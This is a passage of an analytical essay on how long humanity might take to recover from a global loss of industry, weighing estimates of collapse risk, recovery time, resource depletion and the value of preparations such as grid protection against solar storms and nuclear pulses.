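In the model, a power loss stops nearly all industry, but most of it needs restarting rather than repair, so K could jump back within days. An electronics loss is more dangerous because repair crews lose their tools, which lowers s as well as K. In a chip-supply loss, K starts at 1 and s falls slowly as spare parts run out. If s fell to 0.1, industry would shrink by 0.02 a year and take 50 years to disappear, which is probably long enough to rebuild factories for simple chips.

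The model leaves out a lot. It treats all industry as interchangeable, though a country could keep half its factories and still fail because it had lost the ones that make transformers. It omits stored food and fuel, which could carry people through a bad year, and help from outside. Deaths would reduce the number of people to feed, but they would also remove workers and skills. The recovery times are also too short, because industry in the model grows by up to 30% a year, much faster than it did in West Germany or Japan after 1945.

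The model also doesn't cover what happens after K reaches zero. People could still farm by hand and trade, and their grandchildren might build factories.

### Could everyone die?

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be reversible, and add that recovery doesn't have to recreate today's institutions or technology. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord likewise counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if humanity can never recover from it. Human extinction would be the clearest way for a collapse to become permanent.

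An outage is very unlikely to lead directly to a permanent setback. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined what would happen if nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems failed for more than six months. She expects survivors to live on leftover supplies for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she assumes that at least a tenth of them would have what they needed to keep farming.

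She also calculates the chance of extinction after a far worse disaster, which kills 99.9% of humanity and leaves eight million people. Suppose they live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it would be 45%, but it is hard to see why such large groups would nearly always die out.

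The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', so it understates the danger from a disease or a change in climate that affects all of them. Even so, Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than survival only if the population fell to between 8,000 and 80,000. An outage that killed 90% of people everywhere would leave about 800 million survivors, and the evidence does not support a death rate that high even for the United States.

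### Have people used up the easy fuel and metal?

The first industrial countries burned coal that lay near the surface, and much of the easiest coal and ore is now gone. Denkenberger and colleagues list this depletion among the reasons civilisation might not recover, though they note that landfills contain minerals.

Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier than building was the first time. Survivors would start with crops and livestock that were already domesticated and with the ruins of cities, and reforging old iron railings takes less work than smelting iron from ore. He also expects them to find coal more easily than people did in the eighteenth century, because they could use abandoned mines and reserves.

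In a separate draft on recovery, Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tonnes of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. It is an open pit, so miners would not need advanced technology to reach the coal. But the mine would help only people who live within reach of it, and only if the collapse comes before its coal runs out.

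The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people would probably rebuild industry even if 99% of humanity died. In a post, MacAskill (2022) adds "unless we've used up all fossil fuels". He refers to an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding technology from scratch. Dartnell concluded that industrialising again without those fuels would be difficult.

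Charcoal could replace some of the coal. If a hectare of managed woodland yields 4 tonnes of dry wood a year, and charcoal retains half the wood's energy, replacing Britain's coal output of 1850 would take about 35 million hectares of woodland. That is more than one and a half times the area of Great Britain, but less than 1% of the world's forest. Charcoal could therefore start a small steel industry in a wooded country, but a densely populated country would soon run short of trees.

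Wind and water could supply electricity. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so one such windmill would barely support one person's present way of life, but it could run a workshop or a radio station. Rivers could supply far more, and many dams would still be standing.

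Other materials would be harder to get. Most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits is gone, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, to make sulphuric acid for fertiliser and batteries. Rodriguez expects phosphorus for fertiliser to remain plentiful for centuries, but a reader of her draft objects that much of it has washed into lakes and the sea and miners have taken the easiest deposits first.

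#### What if civilisation collapses more than once?

Resources would become a bigger problem with each collapse. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an online essay, considers a series of civilisations that each use up the easiest fuel and ore and leave less for the next. One reply points out that later societies could inherit better technology too. Solar electricity now costs less than electricity from coal, so people who remembered how to make solar panels might not need coal. However, making the panels requires very pure silicon and many other industrial products, so solar power is more useful later in a recovery than at the start.

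*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated repeated collapses in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. In the model, a society uses resources at a steady rate and collapses when they run out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a set fraction of its original resources. Societies were active for about 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future.

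In the least active future, the original resources last 240 years. After each collapse, society is dormant for about 100 years, then a tenth of the resources return and last 24 years. Society is therefore active for 384 of the 1,000 years. It would be active for 624 years if it used resources half as fast, or for 480 years if a fifth of the resources returned each time. The full study also finds that the speed of depletion and the share recovered usually matter most.

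But the researchers chose the numbers to fit their scenarios rather than measuring them in real societies. They describe the least active society as having a low impact on its environment, yet give it the fastest rate of depletion. Their model also can't show whether a collapse would be permanent, because every collapse in it ends in recovery, with the same share of resources restored each time.

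### Would survivors remember enough?

Books would be survivors' main advantage over Roman potters or Greek palace clerks. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war, so some of their books could last for centuries. Survivors who read about germs, clean water and crop rotation would avoid many of the diseases and famines that held their ancestors back. Many would also have seen machines working, and could take apart broken ones to learn how to make new ones.

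Examples don't always preserve a skill, however. Builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon was still standing. People in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses partly to group size. Most pupils end up slightly worse at a craft than their teacher, and a few end up better. A large group has enough of these better pupils to maintain or improve the craft, but a small group may have none for a generation.

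*Irrecoverable collapse*, another online essay, adds that engineers have shown they can store data for a very long time in quartz glass or dehydrated DNA, but hardly anyone has studied how to make an archive useful to people who speak a different language and have only simple tools. A DNA archive would be useless to someone without a laboratory. Printed manuals on well pumps and electric motors would be easier to use, as long as people kept copying them.

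All these arguments concern a collapse that lasts longer than a lifetime. In the first decades after an outage, most surviving engineers could still teach others, unless hunger or violence killed them or they had to spend all their time growing food. The loss of public order could do its most lasting damage by preventing this teaching. If schools and workshops closed for 40 years, students would have books but few people to show them how to do the work.

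### Would industry appear a second time?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari argued that this is a reason to doubt that industry would come back. China and Bengal had many of the conditions historians consider necessary, such as large-scale manufacturing, but neither industrialised on its own. Jebari therefore suspected that industrialisation was a "lucky shot" that depended on more conditions than people realise.

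MichaelA replies that there may not have been time for a second independent case of industrialisation. Farming spread slowly enough that people elsewhere could invent it themselves over thousands of years, but British machines reached other countries within decades, before those countries could develop their own. We would therefore expect to see only one case even if industrialisation were fairly likely.

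David Manheim, in a reply on the same page, makes the more important point that survivors would already know what was possible, as would engineers rebuilding chip factories. A ruler who had seen an old photograph of a tractor would have good reason to pay someone to build one. This answers Jebari's argument in the case of any society that keeps some memory of the modern world, but such a society would still need enough food, trade and peace to spare people for the work.

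Historians disagree about which conditions industrialisation required. Some think that growing markets were enough, and that Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised with better luck. Others stress cheap coal, high wages, wealth from colonies or a culture that rewarded invention. If colonial wealth was essential, as another reply suggests it might have been, it would be hard to repeat. But much of Britain's advantage lay in conditions that encouraged people to invent the steam engine, and survivors would not have to invent it again.

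Climate could be a more lasting obstacle. Farming began only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. Denkenberger and colleagues note that the future climate may be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years. After writing her draft, Rodriguez came to see this as the main reason for pessimism, because extreme warming could make farming much harder and last for hundreds of thousands of years. An outage would reduce emissions, but it could leave people less able to adapt to warming already under way.

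### Would the population grow back?

People who are optimistic about recovery usually assume that survivors would have many children and eventually repopulate the world. If a disaster killed 99% of people and the remaining 80 million grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion after about 460 years.

Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) that much depends on whether the survivors of a disaster can recover. Many philosophers have thought extinction far worse than any smaller disaster because they assumed that survivors can. But if a disaster halved the population, and it forever remained half as large as it would otherwise have been, half of all future lives would be lost. *Irrecoverable collapse* adds that fewer people would produce fewer inventions, so a small population might never regain modern technology.

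Birth rates are already below the level needed to replace the population in most rich countries, so growth is not guaranteed. But people in those countries have contraception, pensions and long schooling, and few farming societies without these have had such small families. A reply to Rodriguez's draft also argues that any decline would correct itself, since groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population. That seems right over many generations, but the food supply could still keep the population far below 8 billion.

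### How long might recovery take?

Rodriguez assumed the worst plausible start, in which people lose both industry and farming. She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it, so the main delay would be the wait for a second industrial revolution. The first came roughly 10,000 years after farming began. That was her best guess for the average wait if history were rerun. Her pessimistic figure was 90,000 years, which assumes that Britain's industrial revolution took great luck.

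She then estimated how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover equipment, offset by used-up resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

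Dividing her two waiting times by the combined range gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Quoting only the second range overstates her pessimism.

Both ranges depend heavily on institutions and values, the part of the estimate that she called "very speculative". Without that part, a second attempt would be between half as fast and nine times as fast as the first, and her pessimistic range would become 10,000 to 165,000 years. A reader of the draft, however, thought that even people who started as hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years. The reader allowed a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to work through the old designs, reasoning that inventing machines had taken far longer than building them.

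Archaeology gives some idea of how long a slower recovery could take. Wand and Hoyer's *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024) found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from early farming to their full preindustrial complexity. Adding about 500 years for industrialisation would give about 3,000 years from farming villages to modern industry, without the benefit of books. Riris and colleagues (2024) studied prehistoric populations over 30,000 years and found that those that declined more often recovered faster, but modern societies have had little such practice.

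#### Where does the 97–99.99% figure come from?

To estimate the chance of recovery, Rodriguez treated it as a race against a natural disaster, such as a supervolcano, that could kill everyone first. If recovery takes T years on average and the yearly chance of natural extinction is p, and both arrive at random, the chance that recovery comes first is:

1 ÷ (1 + pT)

Values for p come from how long humans have already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the history of the genus Homo to put the yearly risk below 1 in 870,000. Using only the 200,000 years our own species has existed, they found it was likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

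| Average recovery time | Risk of 1 in 870,000 | Risk of 1 in 87,000 | Risk of 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 74% | 32% |

Rodriguez's headline range of 97–99.99% assumes the lowest risk. The highest risk is an upper limit, so 32% is better read as a worst case than a prediction. A small, scattered population might be easier to wipe out than past humanity, which would make the columns on the right more realistic. But it would also be spread over more of the world than early humans were.

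The calculation assumes that people would always recover given enough time. If there were a 20% chance that climate, resources or some other obstacle permanently blocked recovery, the chance of recovery could not exceed 80%, however rare supervolcanoes were. The 97–99.99% range therefore shows only that natural disasters are unlikely to interrupt a recovery. When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely.

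### The 2021 estimates of long-term harm

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated each step from the yearly chance of losing nearly all the world's industry to the resulting loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of everything people might achieve in the future. One set of estimates came largely from Denkenberger and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The other came from co-author Anders Sandberg.

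| | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of global industrial loss, average | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Range given for that chance (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.01–1% | 0.05–0.15% |
| Chance over a century at the average rate | 26% | 9% |
| Long-term potential lost if it happens, average | 16% | 7% |
| Yearly chance multiplied by loss | 0.05% | 0.006% |

A 16% loss of potential could mean a 16% chance of losing the whole future, a certain loss of 16% of that potential, or anything between. This is different from a 16% chance that industry never returns, and it also covers other kinds of harm, such as a catastrophe that makes global totalitarianism more likely or leaves people with worse values.

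#### How good is the evidence for the yearly chance?

The average of 0.3% is higher than Denkenberger's own middle estimate of about 0.1%, which is the midpoint of the 0.01–1% range on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. The small possibility of a much higher risk raises the average. At 0.3% a year, the world would lose its industry about once every 330 years.

The researchers knew of no numerical estimates for a worldwide cyberattack, an industry-stopping pandemic or multiple nuclear pulses. They suggested that complete industrial loss might correspond to the solar outbursts of the first millennium, which happened at a rate of about 0.1% a year. But those outbursts may not have brought equally strong magnetic storms, and in the storm models even a very rare storm causes few long outages.

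Sandberg's 0.09% therefore looks more reasonable than 0.3%, though even that is probably too high for solar storms alone. Most of the remaining risk would have to come from the other causes, and nobody can estimate those as precisely as Sandberg's range implies, since its top is only three times its bottom.

#### How much can the poll tell?

People at the conference heard a presentation and then chose one of four ranges for the loss of long-term potential: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% or 10–100%. The researchers replaced each answer with roughly the geometric mean of its range, a midpoint suited to numbers that differ by factors of ten, so they counted 10–100% as 30%.

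Half the respondents chose that range, and their answers contributed 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average. The average would have been about 6% if they had all meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%. The poll shows that many respondents expected serious long-term harm, but the 16% figure comes mostly from how the researchers converted the answers.

The respondents were also an unusual group who had just heard a talk on the danger. Many knew a lot about threats to humanity's survival, but few are likely to have studied how societies rebuild power grids. A related survey gives another reason for caution. Researchers who study global catastrophes estimated that a 10% shortfall in food would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13% on average. Denkenberger and colleagues used that figure for the loss of a tenth of the world's industry. It is nearly as large as the poll's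 16% for the loss of all industry, even though most of the world could still help after the smaller loss. Sandberg's estimates for the two losses were much further apart, at 0.4% and 7%.

Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on preparing for this kind of disaster, and the paper argues that such work deserves more money. The authors disclose this connection. They say their estimates are representative because two of the four had also published on AI safety, the cause they compared theirs with, and because they had polled outsiders. That is a fair partial answer to the concern about bias, and Sandberg's lower figures show that the authors did not all settle on alarming ones. But people who chose to attend a talk on industrial collapse are not very independent, and neither set of estimates is based on past cases or a model of recovery.

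The result is best read as the opinion of a few informed people. Even Sandberg's lower figures would make the loss of industry an important long-term risk, since a 9% chance per century of a 7% loss implies an expected loss of about 0.6% of humanity's future per century. If the true chance of losing industry globally were ten times lower, the expected loss would fall to about 0.06%.

### Could a slower path be better?

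Some people think losing industry for a while might improve humanity's long-term prospects. If the greatest dangers come from new technology, such as advanced AI or engineered diseases, a delay could give people time to become wiser. Losing computers would slow progress on powerful AI more than theoretical work on AI safety, some of which needs only paper. A delay of a thousand years would also be a small loss compared with a future that might last millions of years.

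A society without industry would be more exposed to asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could make a setback permanent, but the added danger is small. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in a thousand years is about 0.1%.

A poor society could support few researchers of any kind. Most work on AI safety involves testing real systems, which would be impossible without working computers, and people who had to plough fields by hand would have little time for theory. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the technology with which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. By that definition, a society that recovered would still face the same threats.

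A society recovering from the collapse might have worse leaders and more fear of its neighbours. Denkenberger and colleagues worry that a traumatised society could pass harmful values on to powerful AI, though they add that these values might fade over the long period before AI returned. Nobody can say whether people would be wiser after a collapse, but it would almost certainly cause hunger and deaths.

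## Which preparations would shorten the setback?

The cheapest protection against solar storms is a plan for disconnecting selected power lines after a storm warning, and New Zealand has used such a plan during two storms. Nothing as cheap and well tested exists for a loss of electronics. Protecting a national grid against a nuclear pulse would cost billions of dollars, and most plans for living without industry have never been put into practice.

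| Measure | Helps most with | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting lines on a warning | Solar storms | About NZ$250,000 to plan for New Zealand | Two real storms, models |
| Devices that block storm currents | Solar storms | About NZ$2 million each | Models, a few installations |
| Hardening against a nuclear pulse | Electronics loss | Perhaps $2–20 billion for the US grid | Laboratory tests, simulations |
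| Manual controls | Cyberattacks | Mostly staff and training | Ukraine in 2015 |
| Spare transformers | Power loss with broken equipment | $1 million to tens of millions each | Routine use after single failures |
| Shortwave radio network | Any loss of communications | About $5 million worldwide | None as a complete system |
| Tested instructions and plans | Any long outage | About $25 million worldwide | Old practice, few modern trials |

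### Acting on a storm warning

A storm current can flow only in a complete loop. It enters the grid through the earth connection of one transformer, runs along a power line and returns to the ground through another. Disconnecting the line breaks the loop and stops the current. If operators choose the right lines, the others can still supply every customer.

Forecasters can often see a cloud of solar plasma leave the Sun a day or more before it arrives. But they cannot measure its magnetic field, which largely determines how strong the storm will be, until it reaches satellites about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. That leaves 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *Industry Exercise 2026* (2026), a report by New Zealand's electricity regulator, the Electricity Authority. Grid operators therefore have to decide in advance which lines to disconnect.

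New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, made its first plan for geomagnetic storms in 2010 (RNZ, 2024) and later improved it with researchers at the University of Otago. Staff carried out the new plan during a storm in May 2024 (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm*, 2025). The storm had no effect on the country's electricity supply, according to Transpower (2024). During another storm in November 2025, Transpower took three lines and a transformer out of service (Electricity Authority, *Eye on electricity*), and consumers noticed nothing (Transpower, *Space weather event passes*, 2025).

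The highest current during the May 2024 storm was 113 amperes. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) reports a calculation that it would have reached at least 200 amperes without the switching. The paper's own model assumes that a transformer has to disconnect at about 250 amperes, so New Zealand might have kept its power even without the switching. The storm is good evidence that staff can carry out the plan and that the plan reduces currents, but not that it prevented a blackout.

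Oughton and colleagues also estimated what an extreme storm would cost New Zealand. In the worst case, the whole country loses power for three days and regains it over the next three, at a cost of up to NZ$3.58 billion, or 0.98% of a year's GDP. In a more detailed version, only the substations with the highest currents lose power, and the cost is at most NZ$1.48 billion. Neither version includes a months-long outage, because the researchers expect transformers to disconnect before they are ruined.

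Researchers found that switching lines, together with a plan to run parts of the grid separately, could save up to NZ$330 for every dollar spent, compared with up to NZ$34.40 for blocking devices. The first ratio is higher because planning costs so little, but blocking devices save more in total. The most expensive version of the plan costs NZ$500,000, so it saves at most NZ$165 million, while the devices save at least NZ$850 million. The planning costs cover only a few weeks of engineers' time and leave out the years of research behind the plan.

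Both ratios assume that the extreme storm happens. If its chance is about 10% per decade, the expected savings over a decade are a tenth as large, or NZ$33 and NZ$3.44 per dollar spent, so both measures would still save more than they cost.

Operators could instead switch off the whole grid until the storm passed. Jehn and colleagues note that a grid is much less likely to suffer damage when it is off. But a shutdown would guarantee a blackout and require a black start afterwards, all to avoid damage that might never happen, so few officials would want to make that choice with 15 minutes' notice.

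### Protecting the equipment

A blocking device sits between a transformer and its earth connection. It contains a capacitor, which stops the nearly steady storm current but lets normal alternating current through. Verma and colleagues warn that reducing the storm current in one part of a grid changes its flow elsewhere, so engineers have to model the whole network before choosing where to install the devices.

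Protection against a nuclear pulse costs much more because it has to cover electronics as well as transformers. The usual figure for the American grid is about $20 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues give this figure for protection against both a pulse and solar storms, and credit it to Pry's testimony to Congress in May 2014. Pry's written statement, *Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014), gives no cost and says only that the work would take about 3.5 years. The $20 billion may come from another part of the hearing, but nobody can check the figure without a list of what the money would buy.

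The Daily Signal's *House Passes Measure to Assess Grid Vulnerability to Electromagnetic Pulse* reports a lower estimate of $2 billion from the EMP Commission. The tenfold difference could reflect how much equipment each estimate covers. Chris Beck, of a group that promotes grid protection, argued at the 2014 hearing that utilities need to protect only the fraction of the grid required to restart it and supply the most important users (U.S. Congress (2014)).

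Even $20 billion would be only about $60 per American. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2014, so that would be about $28 billion today. Denkenberger and colleagues multiply the original figure by five to get $100 billion for the world. The United States generates about a seventh of the world's electricity, so multiplying by seven to get $140 billion would be a more natural guess.

Pry said at the hearing that even if the grid were hardened, a powerful enough weapon could do massive damage to computers, refrigerators and lights in homes, but that a surviving grid would make recovery possible. Utilities could prepare for some of the damage from a pulse by keeping spare relays and controllers in metal cabinets, unplugged from the cables that would carry it into them. These spares would also help if chip factories stopped.

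Manual controls are the main backup against cyberattacks, but they work only if staff practise using them. Utilities can also wire some controls permanently so that nobody can change them remotely, as Jehn and colleagues suggest, although this makes the equipment less convenient to run.

### Restarting sooner

If a disaster destroyed many transformers, spares could save more time than any other measure. Oughton and colleagues put the price of a large transformer at $1–10 million in one passage and tens of millions in another. Replacing the 90 transformers in the nine-substation example might therefore cost from $90 million to a few billion dollars. A country could afford that, but the spares would have to match the transformers that failed.

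Standard transformer designs would help. In 2012, the US government and several companies moved three compact emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston, and crews had them running in less than a week. American utilities also share spares and pay a company to store some. These arrangements suit a regional disaster, but Transpower's head of operations told RNZ that in a global one everyone would want the same parts.

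Local grids that can run alone would let some places restore power without waiting for the wider grid. Oughton and colleagues model a plan for New Zealand's largest aluminium smelter, in which operators separate the smelter and the Manapōuri hydro station from the rest of the grid and run them together. An operator could use the same method to keep a city's hospitals and waterworks running. The method works best where a suitable power station is already nearby, and adding new generators and controls would cost much more than the planning.

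Engineers also need to talk to each other during a restart. In 2018, the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council called for an emergency communications system with its own power that every essential industry could use, according to T&D World. It also recommended that gas pipelines keep supplying black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid, during an outage, and that towns set up sites offering residents several basic services. The country still has no complete system of this kind.

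### Living through a long outage

Denkenberger and colleagues propose a radio network that would tell people what to do if phones and the internet failed worldwide. Ten large shortwave stations would send messages across oceans to 4,000 receivers, each with backup power, a laptop and a printer. All the equipment would stay unplugged until needed. About 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without a motor.

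The estimated cost is $5 million, or about $1,250 per station. That looks low for equipment that someone has to store, test and repair for decades. Each receiver would serve about 1.6 million people on average, so most would get the message from printed sheets or by word of mouth. They would have to trust it, and local officials would have to agree with it. The receivers could not transmit at first, so the senders would not know whether their advice was working. Amateur radio operators could provide some two-way links later. There are about three million worldwide, and perhaps half are licensed for shortwave.

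The rest of the plan, which costs about $30 million in total, covers instructions and agreements between governments. The instructions would explain how to store and treat water, keep warm, build a wood stove, make hand tools from scrap, and convert a car into a cart that an animal can pull. Denkenberger and colleagues want people with no training to try each one so that the writers can correct the instructions. This testing seems the most useful part of the plan for its price, because mistakes in a printed manual are much easier to fix before a disaster than after one.

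*Providing Non-food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, by Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, describes many such methods. If an electric well pump fails, for example, people could remove it and lower a narrow container down the pipe. The researchers expect infectious disease to cause most of the extra deaths if people have food, so they also suggest storing vaccines and antibiotics.

They also calculate how to move people to distant farmland in cargo ships pulled by large kites. A ship at half its normal speed needs about a quarter of the force and an eighth of the power, which one of today's largest kites could supply in a good wind. They estimate that a fifth of the world's ships could move 500 million people each year, while about 60 million would need to move. The passengers would spend a month in shipping containers with two square metres each. The calculation shows that wind could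 provide enough power, but it assumes worldwide cooperation, and nobody has tried converting a large ship without industrial tools.

Wood gas has a much better record. When wood burns with too little air, it gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which can run a petrol engine. Hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe used it during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce, and the US government published instructions for building a wood gas generator in 1989. About 3 kilograms of dry wood replace a litre of fuel, so a truck carrying food that burns 700 litres on a long trip would need about 2 tonnes of wood. The gas is poisonous, and diesel engines need further changes to use it. An engine whose electronics have failed won't run on any fuel.

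### What have governments done?

**New Zealand** has the most thoroughly rehearsed plan for a solar storm of the four governments compared here. The *Interim New Zealand Space Weather Response Plan* (2024), from the National Emergency Management Agency, assigns duties to different parts of government. In May 2026, 266 people from 58 organisations simulated a storm five to seven times stronger than the 2024 storm in a two-day exercise. If induced currents rose by the same factor, switching alone could not keep them below the level at which transformers have to disconnect. The grid operator therefore also practised shutting down vulnerable power stations and telling local companies how much demand to cut.

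After the exercise, companies wanted better tools for deciding whom to cut off, clearer rules for disconnecting generators, and better information about customers who depend on medical equipment. The Electricity Authority also warned that missing information could delay the return of power. However, participants had working phones and email throughout, so the exercise tested a managed shortage rather than a long national blackout.

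The United States requires grid operators to have procedures for solar storms. Grid owners must also check whether their equipment could withstand a once-in-a-century storm and plan fixes for any weak points. No similar federal standard makes utilities protect the grid against a nuclear pulse, although Congress passed a law in 2016 requiring the Department of Homeland Security to plan for one. The armed forces have done more. Michael Frankel, who had worked for the EMP Commission, told the 2014 hearing that the Defense Department had acted on most of the commission's advice, while Homeland Security had hardly responded to 75 recommendations for civilian infrastructure.

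**The United Kingdom** has its own space weather forecasters and a new standard for restarting the grid. By the end of December 2026, the grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. These time limits make the standard a useful test of readiness, though an operator can only partly prove that it would meet them. Jehn and colleagues list Britain among the countries that have protected some systems against an electromagnetic pulse, but say it has chosen to focus on preventing an attack.

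**The European Union** has required restart plans from its grid operators since 2017, and black-start plants must pass a test at least every three years. A 2019 law also makes member states plan for electricity crises and agree on how to help each other. Jehn and colleagues also count the EU's spending on storm forecasts and its many power lines between countries as strengths. Those lines helped Spain restart in 2025.

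These measures mostly address outages that last hours or days. None of the four countries has a civilian grid with widespread protection against an electromagnetic pulse, and according to Jehn and colleagues, no other country does either.

### Which places would cope best?

Jehn and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, names Australia more often than any other country as a good place to survive a global catastrophe. For a loss of infrastructure, Jehn and colleagues also favour New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. Australia and New Zealand produce plenty of food and are far from most places where war is likely. Switzerland and Uruguay have a lot of hydropower, which needs no imported fuel. But the review also lists New Zealand among the places most exposed to solar storms, and Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target.

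The reviewers searched a database of academic work for terms such as "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,200 documents. After three rounds of checking, they kept 75. Experts, who followed no common method, then added 77 that the search had missed. The reviewers noted anything that even one document linked to resilience. They also counted how often documents named each country as resilient, and added countries that they thought had the right features.

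The list reflects how often researchers have discussed a country at least as much as how well it would cope. A small group of authors wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. No document named Switzerland or Uruguay as resilient to a loss of infrastructure, and the reviewers say other countries might fit just as well. They call the list illustrative for these reasons. A proper ranking would need measurements for every country and a decision about how much weight to give each measurement.

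The conflicts between good features are more informative than the list.

- **High technology or simplicity.** Advanced industry can protect a grid and make spare parts, but people who depend less on electronics lose less when they fail.
- **Connection or isolation.** Neighbours can send power and food. Isolation keeps out disease and some cascading failures, but also help.
- **Central direction or local control.** A national government can decide who gets scarce fuel, but a town that has to wait for orders is helpless when communications fail.

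Countries can avoid some of these choices. A grid can be designed to share power with its neighbours in normal times and to split into sections that run on their own in an emergency. A government can set national priorities in advance and let towns act on them if they lose contact with it. Both arrangements cost money and need practice.

The review also finds that trust, low inequality and effective government help in every kind of catastrophe. That is plausible, but much of the modern evidence comes from Covid-19, when power and communications kept working.

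### Is preparation better value than AI safety?

Denkenberger and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the first money spent on preparing for a loss of industry would almost certainly do more for humanity's long-term future than extra money for AI safety. They compared it with AI safety because people who study threats to human survival often consider AI the greatest threat and spend the most money on reducing it.

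With either set of estimates, Denkenberger and the poll's or Sandberg's, the benefit per dollar of preparing for a complete loss of industry is roughly:

yearly chance × years the preparations last × long-term potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

| Average input | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg | How much it favours preparation in the first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3.3 times |
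| Years the preparations last | 25 | 20 | 1.25 times |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 2.3 times |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 13 times |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | 1.7 times |
| Potential saved per $1 million | 0.016% | 0.00008% | About 210 times |

The estimates differ most on how much the preparations would achieve. The 40% comes from the conference poll, which also asked how bad the loss would be after the extra spending. Each range in the poll was ten times the one below it, so an answer one range lower counted as a 90% improvement. Sandberg's 3% is a personal judgement. Trials of the radio network and the instructions could narrow this gap and would be useful whatever the result.

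With the first set of inputs, the whole programme is on average 100 times as valuable per dollar as more AI safety work. With Sandberg's, it is on average only a fifth as valuable, yet the model gives it a 76% chance of being the better choice. The average for AI safety is higher because its estimate includes a small chance of an enormous benefit. Sandberg's figures therefore favour AI safety for someone who wants the highest expected benefit, and preparation for someone who wants the option more likely to be better.

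Both sets strongly favour spending the next dollar on preparation because the paper assumes that the return on each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. It counts less than $100,000 of past spending, which makes the next dollar more than 50 times as valuable as the average dollar in the programme. But the paper says that tens of millions spent on related work, such as low-input farming and open designs for machines, might count. If $10 million of that counted, and the next $30 million still brought the same total benefit, the next dollar would be only about twice as valuable as the average.

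Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by making several inputs pessimistic at once. AI safety came out ahead only after they changed seven inputs in the first set or four in Sandberg's. This is somewhat reassuring, but they took the pessimistic values from their own ranges and kept the assumption about falling returns. The AI side of the comparison also builds on work from 2017 that long predates today's systems, so the ranking is a poor guide to where money should go in 2026. The lives that preparation might save can be a good argument for it, whether or not it beats AI safety.

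### Could backup plans weaken prevention?

Governments might spend less on protecting the grid if they believed people could manage without it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that preparations could also deter attacks, since terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not bother if they expected it to survive. The first set of inputs allows for a 3% change in the plan's effectiveness in either direction and Sandberg's allows for none, but neither assumption is based on evidence.

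A weak plan could do more harm than good if it made officials complacent and so made the catastrophe more likely. If a plan prevented 40% of the harm, the catastrophe would have to become 67% more likely to cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). If it prevented only 3%, a rise of about 3% would be enough.

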